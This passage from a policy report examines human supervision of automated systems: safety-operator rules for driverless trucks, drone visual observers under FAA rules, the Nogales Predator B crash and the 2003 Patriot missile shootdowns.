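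| Colorado, 2025 | Commercial vehicles | Hold a commercial licence, monitor the system, step in to prevent unsafe or illegal driving | Governor vetoed it |
| Massachusetts, 2025 | All automated vehicles | Monitor the vehicle and intervene if necessary | Before legislators in October 2025 |
| Minnesota, 2026 | Commercial vehicles of any weight | Hold the right licence and sit in the driver's seat | In committee in April 2026 |
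| Alabama, 2026 | Trucks with oversized or overweight loads | Be on board as the driver | Passed the Senate; in the House in April 2026 |

Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, argued that the 2025 bill could slow innovation that might make roads safer. He vetoed another bill in 2026, according to *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Jenkins, 2026), which also lists failed bills in Delaware, Indiana, Maryland and Texas.

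Unions have had more success blocking laws than getting them passed. By May 2026, they had stopped proposals favourable to driverless vehicles in at least eight states that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Driverless Car Legalization Push Stalls* (2026).

### What the operator would have to be able to do

As introduced, AB 316 prohibited heavy automated vehicles from running on public roads without a "human safety operator physically present". The operator had to be "trained in operating and shutting off the vehicle" and meet all state and federal qualifications for that type of vehicle, whether or not the automation was driving.

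This wording requires the operator to be present, trained and licensed. According to the committee staff's summary, the bill did not specify where in the truck the operator must sit, how the company must check that they are paying attention, or how quickly they must be able to take control. Vasquez, the safety driver in Uber's fatal Tempe crash, would have satisfied an equivalent rule for cars, since she was trained, on board and able to switch the system off.

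Aguiar-Curry clearly intended more than that, because she told the committee that the operator would supervise the vehicle and respond to emergencies. The Colorado bill came closer to making this a legal duty by requiring the driver to monitor the system and step in. But a duty to intervene doesn't ensure that operators are able to, so a legislature that wanted them to intervene successfully would also need to require evidence that they can.

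### The safety arguments

Supporters first cite the trucks' weight. Teamsters California (2026), the state organisation of the truck drivers' union, points out that a truck can weigh 80,000 pounds, up to 16 times as much as a robotaxi, and travels at freeway speed. At 65 mph, such a truck has about 55 times the kinetic energy of the robotaxi at 35 mph. The California Labor Federation, a co-sponsor of AB 316, warned that a truck braking suddenly on a freeway could cause a mass-casualty crash. It added that police and firefighters can push a stalled car aside but not a loaded truck.

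A truck's weight is a good reason to demand more proof before it drives itself, but it also makes it harder for a human supervisor to prevent a crash at the last second. Suppose a car brakes at 7 metres per second squared and a loaded truck at 5. From 65 mph, the car stops in about 60 metres and the truck in about 84. At that speed, the truck covers the extra 24 metres in about 0.8 seconds, so its supervisor has that much less time to notice that the software has failed and hit the brake. One supporter of a New York bill said in a statement from the New York State Senate that with a human operator present, harmful errors "become easily preventable". The experiments on supervising driver assistance contradict this.

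Several of the other arguments concern what happens once the truck has stopped, where a person has minutes to act:

- **Breakdowns.** A driver can put out flares or warning triangles, make small repairs and direct traffic.
- **Fires.** Truck drivers must carry extinguishers. The committee's staff cite 212,500 vehicle fires in the United States in 2018, which killed 560 civilians, though that count covers all vehicles and doesn't show how many fires truck drivers put out.
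- **Inspections and police stops.** An officer at the roadside can question a driver, check papers and ask for a door to be opened.
- **Other people's emergencies.** The Labor Federation argues that drivers have risked their lives to save strangers out of "compassion and solidarity", which no technology can replicate.

A person in the cab would probably do some good in all these cases without having to watch the road for hours, but other arrangements can cover part of the work. *Has the Autonomous Trucking Revolution Arrived?* (Fong, 2026) reports that federal regulators now let automated trucks use warning beacons mounted on the cab instead of triangles. A beacon gives approaching drivers less notice than a triangle placed some distance behind the trailer. Roadside crews can handle repairs but may arrive too late to fight a fire.

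Supporters also say an operator could take over if hackers seized control of the truck. That would work only if the operator could still brake and steer while the computer was sending conflicting commands, so the law would need to require a shut-off that software cannot block.

Industry groups replied that legislators had already given the DMV and the highway patrol the job of setting safety standards, and called AB 316 a "one-size-fits all technology ban". They argue for automation largely on the basis of human error, which they often blame for 94% of collisions. The figures for trucks give this argument less support. In 2020, investigators recorded a driver-related factor, such as speeding, for 32% of large-truck drivers in fatal crashes, compared with 55% of car drivers. For 63% of the trucks involved, the critical event was another vehicle, person, animal or object in the truck's lane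 or moving into it.

An automated truck might still avoid many of those crashes by braking sooner than a person would. But the committee's staff noted that automatic emergency braking could provide some of this benefit with a driver at the wheel, and cited a 2022 NHTSA study that credited it with 54% fewer injury crashes.

### The employment arguments

The Teamsters are open about wanting to protect jobs, and they warned in a 2026 complaint that self-driving trucks could eventually eliminate the work of more than 200,000 drivers in California. In 2023 the head of the Labor Federation put the loss at a quarter of a million jobs, according to Fortune (2023). The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, which opposed AB 316, estimated in a study that full adoption could put about 461,000 long-haul drivers' jobs at risk. It expected layoffs to come slowly and displaced drivers to find short-haul work.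 Other research that the committee's staff cite casts some doubt on whether drivers would find that work, because 40% of the long-haul drivers interviewed lived in rural areas, away from the cities where short-haul jobs would be.

Labour makes up roughly 40% of the cost of trucking, according to the same research. Requiring a paid driver in the cab therefore removes most of the saving that developers hope to sell, so they treat the requirement as a ban. This expense also gives both sides a large financial interest in how legislators judge the safety evidence.

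The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Embracing the future* argues that safety is a cover for protecting existing jobs. Whatever the motive, the safety arguments should be judged on their evidence, and protecting people from sudden unemployment is a legitimate aim for a legislature. Newsom accepted that aim as legitimate and rejected the idea that either worker protection or innovation "must yield to the other".

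Protecting safety and protecting jobs call for different laws. If safety is the reason for requiring an operator, the requirement should end once a company shows that its trucks are as safe without one, and the operator must be able to intervene in the meantime. If jobs are the reason, neither condition matters, because the operator is paid whether or not they can intervene. Legislators could then compare the requirement with retraining, compensation or a slower roll-out, which might protect drivers better than employing some of them as operators.

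### California opens its roads

On 28 April 2026 the California DMV lifted its ban on self-driving trucks. Trucks now go through the same sequence of permits as robotaxis, starting with a safety driver on board. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a heavy vehicle needs 500,000 test miles at each phase, ten times as many as a car. The law firm Covington (2026) adds that a company must log at least a million miles before commercial deployment, 200,000 of them in California.

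The company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle and its operation are safe. The DMV must be satisfied that the system poses no "unreasonable risk", which the rules do not define, before it grants a deployment permit. Remote drivers and assistants must meet licensing and training standards, and trucks still have to stop at weigh stations. The state thus requires an operator to be present in trucks at first, but a company that meets this requirement can later qualify to run them without one.

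Teamsters California sued on 5 August, mainly on economic grounds. California agencies must publish a full impact assessment for any regulation with an effect above $50 million in its first year. Riquelmy's *Union sues California over plans to fast-track autonomous trucks* reports that the DMV put the cost at $5.8 million and expected no job losses, while the union estimates $288 million in direct costs and almost $576 million in total. The union also accuses the DMV of failing to consider the danger to other motorists.

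If the union wins, the court could cancel the new rules, which would presumably bring back the ban until the DMV had done the assessment. The court could not impose the operator requirement that Newsom vetoed. That would take a new law or a new governor's policy, and Xavier Becerra promised during his campaign for governor to reverse the truck rules.

Teamsters California also cites a poll in which four in five California voters supported requiring a human safety operator in all self-driving trucks and delivery vehicles. The poll is decent evidence that an operator would reassure people, but it doesn't show whether an operator would make these vehicles safer.

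*California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) reports that the DMV issued the first truck-testing permits to Aurora and Kodiak within days of the lawsuit. By late September, Kodiak was hauling produce between Fresno and Los Angeles with a safety driver behind the wheel.

### Aurora's observer

Texas let Aurora run trucks with nobody in the driver's seat much earlier. The company announced on 1 May 2025 that the trucks were carrying freight between Dallas and Houston, with an observer in the back on some trips. About two weeks later, it moved the observer to the front.

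In *Updating Our Driverless Operations*, Urmson (2025), Aurora's chief executive, wrote that the truck maker Paccar had asked for a person in the driver's seat because of "certain prototype parts" in its vehicle, parts he didn't name. Aurora agreed out of respect for a long-time partner. Urmson was confident that the truck could operate safely without anyone in the seat, citing a safety case built on 2.7 million tests.

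Accounts conflict on what the observer could do. Insurance Journal's *Driverless Trucking Firm Aurora Puts Human Back in Driver's Seat* (2025) reported that the person would be able to intervene if needed. An Aurora spokesperson denied this in Heavy Duty Trucking's *Why Aurora Put Drivers Back Behind the Wheel of Its Autonomous Trucks* (2025), saying that observers did not "operate or intervene" in driverless mode and "could be in any seat". Their job was to watch, and to help get the truck moving again if it pulled over. Both accounts could be true if the observer had working controls but was told not to use them.

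Federal rules limit how long a truck driver may drive, but Aurora told Overdrive, for *Aurora adds 1K-mile 'driverless' lane*, that its observers didn't have to follow those limits because the software was doing the driving. An observer could therefore sit behind the wheel for longer than the law would let them drive. That makes sense if observers have no part in safety, but it would be a poor arrangement if anyone were counting on them in an emergency.

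By Aurora's account, the observer did nothing to prevent crashes. If a prototype part had failed at speed, a person with orders not to intervene would have been no help. Paccar may have expected more of the observer than Aurora did, or wanted to protect itself from blame if one of its trucks crashed with an empty seat, but Urmson's statement doesn't make clear which.

The arrangement lasted about 14 months and ended because Aurora changed trucks. *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the company launched a new fleet of trucks, made by International, with nobody behind the wheel. An employee sometimes rides in the rear seat to help with breakdowns, but Aurora insists that this person neither drives nor supervises. Paccar had not changed its position, and its chief executive told investors that summer that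 the company had "no plans to take the driver out", according to Transport Topics' *Paccar leaves drivers in autonomous trucks for now*.

Kodiak has kept its observers longer and given them more to do. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026) reports that the company plans to start driverless freight between the two cities by the end of 2026. In September a safety observer was still in the cab, and Kodiak said its trucks were completing the trip without the observer taking control. It also said that, by its own measure, 93% of the claims and evidence in its safety case were materially complete.

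Kodiak's observers can take over, so a run of trips without a takeover is some evidence of how well its software drives. Aurora's observers were not supposed to intervene under any circumstances, so the lack of interventions on its trips is no evidence. Kodiak's evidence is still weak without the number of trips, and a lack of takeovers could also mean that the observer had stopped paying attention.

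### What the mileage can support

Aurora's system had driven nearly 440,000 driverless miles by the end of June 2026. The company reports no collisions attributed to its system in the first 250,000 miles, which it had driven by January. Kodiak's trucks have covered more than 3.5 million automated miles between Dallas and Houston since 2019, with people on board. They have also logged more than 40,000 hours with nobody in the cab for Atlas Energy Solutions in the Permian Basin, an oil region of Texas and New Mexico. The trucks in the Permian Basin run on private roads, which have much less traffic.

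None of this can show whether driverless trucks are safer than human drivers. Zero collisions in 250,000 miles is consistent with a true rate as high as 12 per million miles, and Aurora's count of "attributed" collisions leaves out crashes it considers someone else's fault. Injuries and deaths are rarer still. The committee's staff cite national averages for all vehicles of 77 injuries per 100 million miles in 2013 and 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles in 2020. At those rates, 440,000 miles of ordinary driving would produce about a third of one injury and less than a hundredth of a death. Aurora would need to drive about 220 million miles without a death, 500 times its total, to be reasonably sure that its death rate is below the average.

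The figures are even weaker evidence about the effect of an observer. Most of Aurora's "driverless" miles presumably had someone in the driver's seat, and Kodiak's supervised miles on public roads are not comparable with the miles its trucks drove on private roads with no one aboard. The IIHS study of Waymo doesn't help either, because it covers cars and excludes freeways.

California's new permits could eventually produce a better comparison, since each company must test the same kind of truck first with a safety driver and then without one. Half a million miles per phase is too few to compare injuries, but the DMV now collects data on hard braking and system failures, which happen much more often. A clear rise in either during the driverless phase would be a useful warning.

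### Federal policy

The US Department of Transportation had no comprehensive rules for driverless trucks as of late 2026. Its safety regulations for trucking companies assume a human driver, so it is unclear how rules on licences, working hours and roadside inspections apply to a truck without one.

On 3 September the department published a national strategy for automated vehicles, which Lockridge (2026) describes in *What DOT’s Automated Vehicle Strategy Means for Trucking*. The department plans a rule on how companies operate, inspect, repair and maintain automated trucks, and wants to make it easier for the trucks to cross state lines. The strategy changes no regulations and doesn't authorise driverless trucks nationwide, but its priorities point away from requiring a person in the cab.

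Congress may settle the matter before the department does. A bill by the California congressman Vince Fong would override state laws on automated trucks and create a national framework. By the end of September it had become part of the Build America 250 Act, a large transport bill that Congress was still considering. If the act passes with Fong's measure intact, state legislatures could lose the power to require a human operator.

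## Remote pilots and visual observers for civil drones

Federal rules already require one responsible person for each small commercial drone in the United States, much as the truck drivers' unions want for trucks. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) introduced these rules, known as Part 107, in 2016 for drones of up to 55 pounds. The agency is now close to issuing a second set, Part 108, which would let companies fly drones far out of anyone's sight and let one person oversee many of them.

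### What the person on the ground must do

In its explanation of the line-of-sight rule, reprinted by Rupprecht Law, the FAA starts from the general duty of anyone operating an aircraft to stay vigilant. A drone has nobody on board to look out, so Part 107 requires someone on the ground to do it.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Visual line of sight aircraft operation* requires the remote pilot to be able to see the drone throughout the flight, using nothing stronger than glasses or contact lenses. This is meant to let the pilot track the drone's position and heading, watch for other aircraft, and make sure the drone endangers nobody. The pilot may share this work with a visual observer, who scans the sky and keeps track of the drone by eye. Another rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) bars anyone from commanding or observing more than one drone at a time. CSIS's *Beyond Line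 of Sight* explains that a company needs an individual waiver to fly beyond visual line of sight.

The observer is there mainly to prevent collisions with crewed aircraft. Williams and Gildea (2014), in *A Review of Research Related to Unmanned Aircraft System Visual Observers*, add that observers can warn of power lines and of people wandering too close.

The line-of-sight rule also keeps drones near their pilots, which limits how many other aircraft the drones can meet even if the observer is not paying attention. In theory, a person with good eyesight can just make out an object one foot across from 3,438 feet away. But the NTSB considers that an aircraft must look at least 12 times larger than the smallest visible size to have a reasonable chance of being seen. By that standard, the one-foot object would have to be within 286 feet.

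### How far observers can see

*Detecting and Assessing Collision Potential of Aircraft and Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Vance, Wallace and colleagues, 2017) tested ten observers, all pilots or student pilots. A four-seat Cessna 172 flew towards a small drone, staying 200 feet above it for safety. The observers noticed the Cessna on every pass, on average when it was 1.6 miles away and 54 seconds from crossing the drone's path, though on one pass they had only 13 seconds.

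The distance at which observers detect an approaching aircraft depends heavily on the aircraft. Dolgov (2016), in *Moving towards Unmanned Aircraft Systems Integration into the National Airspace System*, tested three trained observers in the New Mexico desert. ASSURE's *Validation of Visual Operation Standards for Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2023), a study for the FAA by a group of universities, covers 340 approaches by two types of light aircraft in Kansas. Vance and colleagues also summarise tests that Crognale published in 2009, in which observers wearing earplugs looked for an approaching drone with a 10-foot wingspan.

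| Tests | Approaching aircraft | Average distance when seen | Approximate warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crognale | Drone, 10-foot wingspan | 0.2 miles | 13 seconds |
| Dolgov, by day | Two-seat light-sport aircraft | 0.8 miles | 32 seconds |
| Vance and colleagues | Cessna 172 | 1.6 miles | 54 seconds |
| ASSURE, Kansas | Cessna 172 | 1.9 miles | 63 seconds |
| ASSURE, Kansas | Cirrus SR20, a faster aircraft | 1.5 miles | 41 seconds |

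Except for Vance and colleagues' figure, which they measured, the warning times are distances divided by speeds.

FAA guidance allows the pilot of a crewed aircraft at least 12.5 seconds to see another aircraft, recognise the danger, decide what to do and turn away. A drone crew needs longer, because the observer has to alert the pilot. In Kansas, observers called for a manoeuvre about 2 seconds after seeing the aircraft, the pilot began it about 17 seconds later, and the climb or descent took another 22 seconds. The total of 41 seconds equals the average warning for the Cirrus. The actual margin is a little larger, because a drone climbing at the average rate in those tests gained 100 feet in about 10 seconds. But in Crognale's tests, observers gave at least 12 seconds' warning in only 118 of 240 trials.

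### Judging whether paths will cross

Observers were better at seeing the aircraft than at judging where it was going. Vance and colleagues asked them how long the aircraft would take to reach the drone, and their estimates were off by an average of 17 seconds. In 26 of 37 cases, they overestimated the time.

Eight of the ten also had the illusion that the drone was level with the Cessna or above it, although they knew it was 200 feet below. One, an experienced commercial pilot, called the illusion "overpowering". An observer who believed the illusion might tell the remote pilot to climb, which would take the drone towards the Cessna.

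The Kansas tests give the best measure of how much observers help, because the researchers worked out what would have happened if nobody had intervened. They tested extended line-of-sight flights, in which the observer watches the sky around a drone that may be too far away to see. If the drone had held its speed and height, the 336 usable approaches would have produced 54 near mid-air collisions, defined as passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

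| What the crew did | Near mid-air collisions expected with no intervention | Near mid-air collisions that occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Climbed or descended | 32 | 4 |
| Held course | 22 | 18 |
| Total | 54 | 22 |

Four of the expected near-collisions didn't happen even though the crew held course, presumably because the drone didn't fly exactly as the calculation assumed. If the same proportion applies to all 54, about 44 would have happened if every crew had held course, and the crews prevented half of those.

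ASSURE concludes that observers may not reliably prevent collisions and urges caution in relying on them beyond line of sight. That caution is fair if the observer is the only protection, but preventing half of the near-collisions is still a substantial benefit. Most failures were errors of judgement. In 18 of the 22 near-collisions that occurred, the observer had decided that the drone did not need to move.

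Observers might do better when they can see both aircraft, as Part 107 intends. Crognale found that they could not judge the risk of collision without seeing both. But small drones are hard to keep in view. Dolgov's observers kept one model in sight 36% of the time by day and a smaller one 30%, even with binoculars available. The observer in contact with the drone's pilot still identified 10 of 15 daytime collision courses in time.

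All these observers knew that an aircraft was coming, usually within minutes. A working observer may stand in a field for hours without seeing one, and Mackworth's participants missed more and more signals during similarly monotonous watches. Williams and Gildea describe a 1950s experiment in which observers who knew the direction of approach saw a DC-3 airliner 11 to 14 miles away, while those who had to search for it saw it at only 3 to 5 miles. A receiver that picks up aircraft position broadcasts and shows the observer where to look would therefore probably help more than another reminder to stay alert.

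The crewed aircraft's pilot is unlikely to make up for an observer's mistake. In *Pilot Visual Detection of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Wallace, Loffi and colleagues (2018) found that pilots in the air saw a drone fitted with strobe lights in only 7.7% of encounters. Airport tower controllers did better, noticing a small drone near the airfield in 19 of 72 cases, but they generally misjudged its height (Volpe Center, 2019).

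### The Predator B crash near Nogales

A remote pilot can cause a crash as well as fail to prevent one. Crashes caused by the pilot are the added harm in the net-benefit formula. On 25 April 2006, a Predator B belonging to US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) crashed in the desert near Nogales, Arizona, within 100 yards of a house, but nobody was hurt. The drone had a 66-foot wingspan and could weigh up to 10,000 pounds.

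An employee of the manufacturer, General Atomics, was flying the drone from a control station with two nearly identical consoles, one for the pilot and one for the camera operator. A lever on the pilot's console kept the engine's fuel on in the forward position and shut it off in the middle position. The matching lever on the camera console controlled the camera's iris and usually sat in the middle. If the pilot transferred control to the camera console, that console's lever became the fuel control.

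According to the NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007), the pilot's console froze shortly after 3:30 a.m., and he decided to switch to a second one. He was in a hurry and did not use the checklist, which called for matching the second console's levers to the first's. When he transferred control at 3:32:57, he cut off the engine's fuel. An engine warning appeared four seconds later, but the system used the same tone for every fault, and a technician who heard it thought they had lost the satellite link.

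The pilot saw the aircraft losing height and didn't know why. He deliberately cut the radio link because the aircraft was programmed to respond to a lost link by climbing and flying a preset route until the crew regained contact. Without an engine, it could not climb, and it glided below the reach of the radio. To save battery power, it had already shut down its satellite link and the transponder that showed air traffic controllers where it was. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), the second console was working, and the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the problem quickly.

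The pilot had to act when the console froze, but he did not have to hurry. The autopilot was set to hold altitude, speed and heading, so the aircraft would probably have kept flying while he read the checklist. A person eventually had to step in because the aircraft could not land without a link. Leaving everything to the lost-link program would also have been risky, because another pilot had set its initial altitude to 9,000 feet, well below the protected airspace that began at 14,000.

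The pilot had 519 hours on the earlier Predator A, which had no such lever to match, but only 27 on the Predator B. He had also missed five training events, including one on handing over control in the air. CBP therefore allowed him to fly only with an instructor in the control station. But the instructor was in a building across the ramp, and the pilot had to phone him. When the instructor arrived, he saw that the levers were in the wrong position, but by then the control station could no longer reach the aircraft.

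Proper training or the instructor might have prevented the crash. A design change would have been more dependable because it would not rely on anyone remembering a step in an emergency. After the accident, engineers proposed making the system prevent the transfer of control while the lever positions did not match. The NTSB also asked for distinct warnings in order of urgency, a way to restart the engine after losing the link, and a backup pilot or an equally safe alternative.

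CBP and General Atomics had reason to expect trouble. The consoles had frozen nine times in three months, twice on the day of the flight, and the staff treated this as routine. In 2004 a Coast Guard crew had shut down a very similar aircraft's engine in the same way, but restarted it. An early FlightGlobal report attributed the Nogales crash to operator error. The NTSB cited both the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the instructor's absence as the probable cause, and listed the frozen consoles, poor maintenance and CBP's weak oversight as contributing factors.

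### Part 108 and the company's responsibility

The FAA published its proposal for Part 108 on 7 August 2025. It would replace most individual waivers with a standard approval process for deliveries, inspections, farming and similar work. According to AirData, the main difference from the existing rules is that Part 108 would regulate organisations rather than individual remote pilots, and drones could weigh up to 1,320 pounds. The company would be responsible for the safety of its flights, and its staff would oversee several drones at once, intervening when necessary.

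This makes the company responsible for things only it can control, such as console design, maintenance and staffing. At Nogales, these mattered at least as much as the pilot's skill. It also makes one employee less likely to take the blame for the whole system, although a company could still discipline whoever was on duty.

The most disputed part of the proposal concerns right of way. According to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026), a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position electronically would sometimes have to give way to a drone. Exceptions would apply near airports and heliports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. DroneXL (2026) describes the change as reversing a foundational rule of the air.

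Pilots' groups object that it would endanger people who fly low in aircraft that don't broadcast their position. Supporters reply that drones can easily avoid aircraft that do, but need heavier and more expensive sensors to detect those that don't. They would rather have pilots carry a transmitter.

The detection studies support the pilots' objection. A pilot who sees a drone in fewer than one encounter in ten cannot reliably give way to it. In these cases, the rule would shift responsibility for keeping watch from an observer on the ground, who usually sees a light aircraft coming, to a pilot who seldom sees the drone. After a collision, the pilot could be at fault for breaking a rule that was almost impossible to follow. But the studies also support the case for transmitters, because human eyesight protects both sides poorly. Requiring transmitters outright, or requiring drones to detect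 aircraft that don't transmit, would address the danger more directly than changing who must yield.

The FAA had received more than 3,000 comments on its proposed rule by October 2025, according to DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025). It reopened the comment period in January 2026 to ask about electronic broadcasting and right of way. The FAA missed the 1 February deadline that an executive order had set for the final rule. It sent the rule to the White House for review on 10 July, and the review was still under way on 3 December, four days before the deadline set by Congress. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has found gaps in the FAA's planning for how crewed and uncrewed aircraft will communicate and avoid each other.

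### How many drones one person can oversee

Robotics researchers estimate how many machines one person can run with a measure called fan-out:

Fan-out = (time a machine can run unattended + time it then needs attention) ÷ time it needs attention

If a drone runs unattended for 59 minutes and then needs a minute's help, the fan-out is 60. This is an upper limit because it assumes that no two drones need help at the same time. If one person oversees 20 such drones and they need help at random times, the person is busy a third of the time. When a drone needs help, there is roughly a 30% chance that the person is already helping another.

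How long a drone can wait for help depends on the problem. A drone that cannot find its delivery spot can hover for a minute, but one on a collision course needs help immediately. Even a crew watching a single drone in Kansas took about 41 seconds to see the danger and finish moving the drone out of the way. One person can therefore oversee 20 drones safely only if the drones avoid other aircraft automatically. A storm or a network fault may also affect the whole fleet at once. The company then needs either enough staff to handle all the failures together or a way for every drone to land safely by itself.

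The Nogales crash shows the risk of relying on averages. The NTSB noted that one pilot may manage routine flights well, but an emergency can quickly overload them. The Nogales pilot was responsible for only one aircraft and had a technician there to help.

The FAA could get better evidence from flights under waivers by comparing near-collisions per flight hour with and without observers. To show how many drones a person can handle, it would also need to record how many each person was overseeing, how often the drones needed help and how long they waited for it. It could collect these data in the second phase of its BEYOND trials, which will cover flights at airports, in controlled airspace and across borders, according to *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration* (Daleo, 2026).

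## Operators of the Patriot missile system and other automated weapons

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its radar detects and classifies approaching objects, and soldiers at a console decide whether to shoot at them, sometimes in a minute or less. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.

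US Patriot units fired on 11 targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles. The other two were a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and three airmen died. Operators were at the consoles in both shootdowns and could have stopped them.

### A Tornado that looked like a missile

At 2:48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, coming straight at them on their radar screen. Their equipment sent the object an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

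The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot computer classified objects mainly by how they flew and whether they answered the identification query. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered missiles from around the world, not just those known to be in Iraq, and were broad enough to fit a Tornado coming in to land. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also answered a second, unencrypted query, but the battery didn't have the codes for it. A transponder without power might not have answered that query either.

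The crew had about a minute to decide, far longer than the safety driver had in Tempe, and could have prevented the deaths by waiting. The inquiry found that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and a crew that waits when the target is a real anti-radiation missile may die. This crew also had little other information, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

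The inquiry listed eight contributing factors, including the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, crew training and the aircraft's route. US Central Command, which ran the war, put more weight on the transponder. It found that the crew had followed the rules and not been negligent, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

### The F/A-18 and the order to get ready

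After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted another check before any launch. Some units left their system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. This precaution may have helped cause the second shootdown on 2 April.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's account of how Patriot missiles shot down Lieutenant Nathan White's F/A-18 as he flew back to the carrier Kitty Hawk. One Patriot battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery also took the jet for a missile, heading for the battery and the troops it was defending. Each unit's report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered two launches.

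John Hawley gives a different account in *Patriot Wars* (2017). He is an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s and later studied both shootings for the Army. He writes that radar interference had produced a false track where there was no missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare. He had forgotten, or did not know, that the batteries were in automatic mode, in which the first launcher to become ready would fire. The interceptor, which steers itself at the end of its flight, found no missile and homed in on the F/A-18.

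If Hawley is right, a human's order caused the launch, but nobody decided to fire. If Central Command is right, three groups checked the target and all got it wrong. Their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed because they shared reports and relied on the same kind of radar and software.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not stopped the interceptor in flight. Hawley considered this unfair and an example of hindsight bias. Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted, although its investigation found violations of standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. White's father, a former combat pilot, did not hold the soldiers responsible. The operators therefore received much less blame than Elish's moral crumple zone would predict.

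### Why crews trusted the screen

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, called Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. It also found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. This approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were only nine enemy missiles to engage among some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft.

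With so many friendly aircraft, even a very low error rate can kill people. If the system misclassified one flight in 20,500 as a missile, it would produce two false alarms in 41,000 flights, and two of its 11 alarms would be wrong. A crew that knew this would still be right to think most alarms were real. But the nine genuine targets were all ballistic missiles, so the only "anti-radiation missile" that US crews shot at was the Tornado. If their training had covered the threat in Iraq, they would have had good reason to doubt the symbol for an anti-radiation missile in particular.

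Hawley traces the crews' trust to the system's origins. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system designed to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly and objects are much easier to misidentify. Hawley's early studies found that Patriot's software handled ambiguous cases badly, and the Army told units not to use the automatic mode when it first fielded the system in 1984.

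That changed with the Gulf War of 1991. Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage each step, so crews switched to automatic mode and fired at Iraqi Scuds. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but the Army was confident in the automation after the war. It then gave crews less training and assigned less experienced people to them. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning of trouble. A specialist on the Army's investigating team later told him that it "predicted everything that happened".

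By 2003, Patriot crews were formally allowed to overrule the system but were poorly prepared to do so. In automatic mode, they had few chances to influence an engagement other than by stopping it. They trained mostly through drills in which success meant following the procedure correctly. The general in charge of air defence described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". To overrule the computer in that minute, a soldier would have needed to know how it classified objects, when it went wrong and what else was in the sky. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated. The law had long required "positive human control" of such weapons, but in his experience developers and users thought a "warm body" at the console was enough.

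*Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), also by Hawley, identifies automation bias among the crews as a main cause, but traces it to decisions that developers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. His team spent the summer and autumn of 2004 reading documents, interviewing people and watching crews train. Their findings are good evidence of why crews trusted the system, but they don't show how often crews overruled it, and Hawley doesn't count the false alarms that crews caught.

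*Machine Failing* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, puts more emphasis on how the military buys and develops software. Ding applies this explanation to the Patriot shootings and to the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Hawley partly agrees, complaining that the Pentagon fixes a system's requirements at the start and tests it with real operators only when it is too late to redesign anything. If they are right, both better crews and a computer that did not show a landing aircraft as a missile would have helped.

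### What the Army changed

The quickest and most drastic change came after a Patriot shot down the F/A-18, when the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. They launched nothing more during the invasion. Ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask for permission, so the rule protected aircraft by largely giving up missile defence. No more Iraqi missiles came, which Hawley attributes to luck. The Air Force still held the authority to fire when he wrote in 2017.

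Engineers later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to explicitly consent to each engagement. It serves the same purpose as putting launchers on standby, with less potential for confusion. Weapon Safe would probably have prevented the F/A-18 shooting, since by Hawley's account nobody meant to fire, but it would not have prevented the Tornado shooting, because that Patriot crew fired deliberately.

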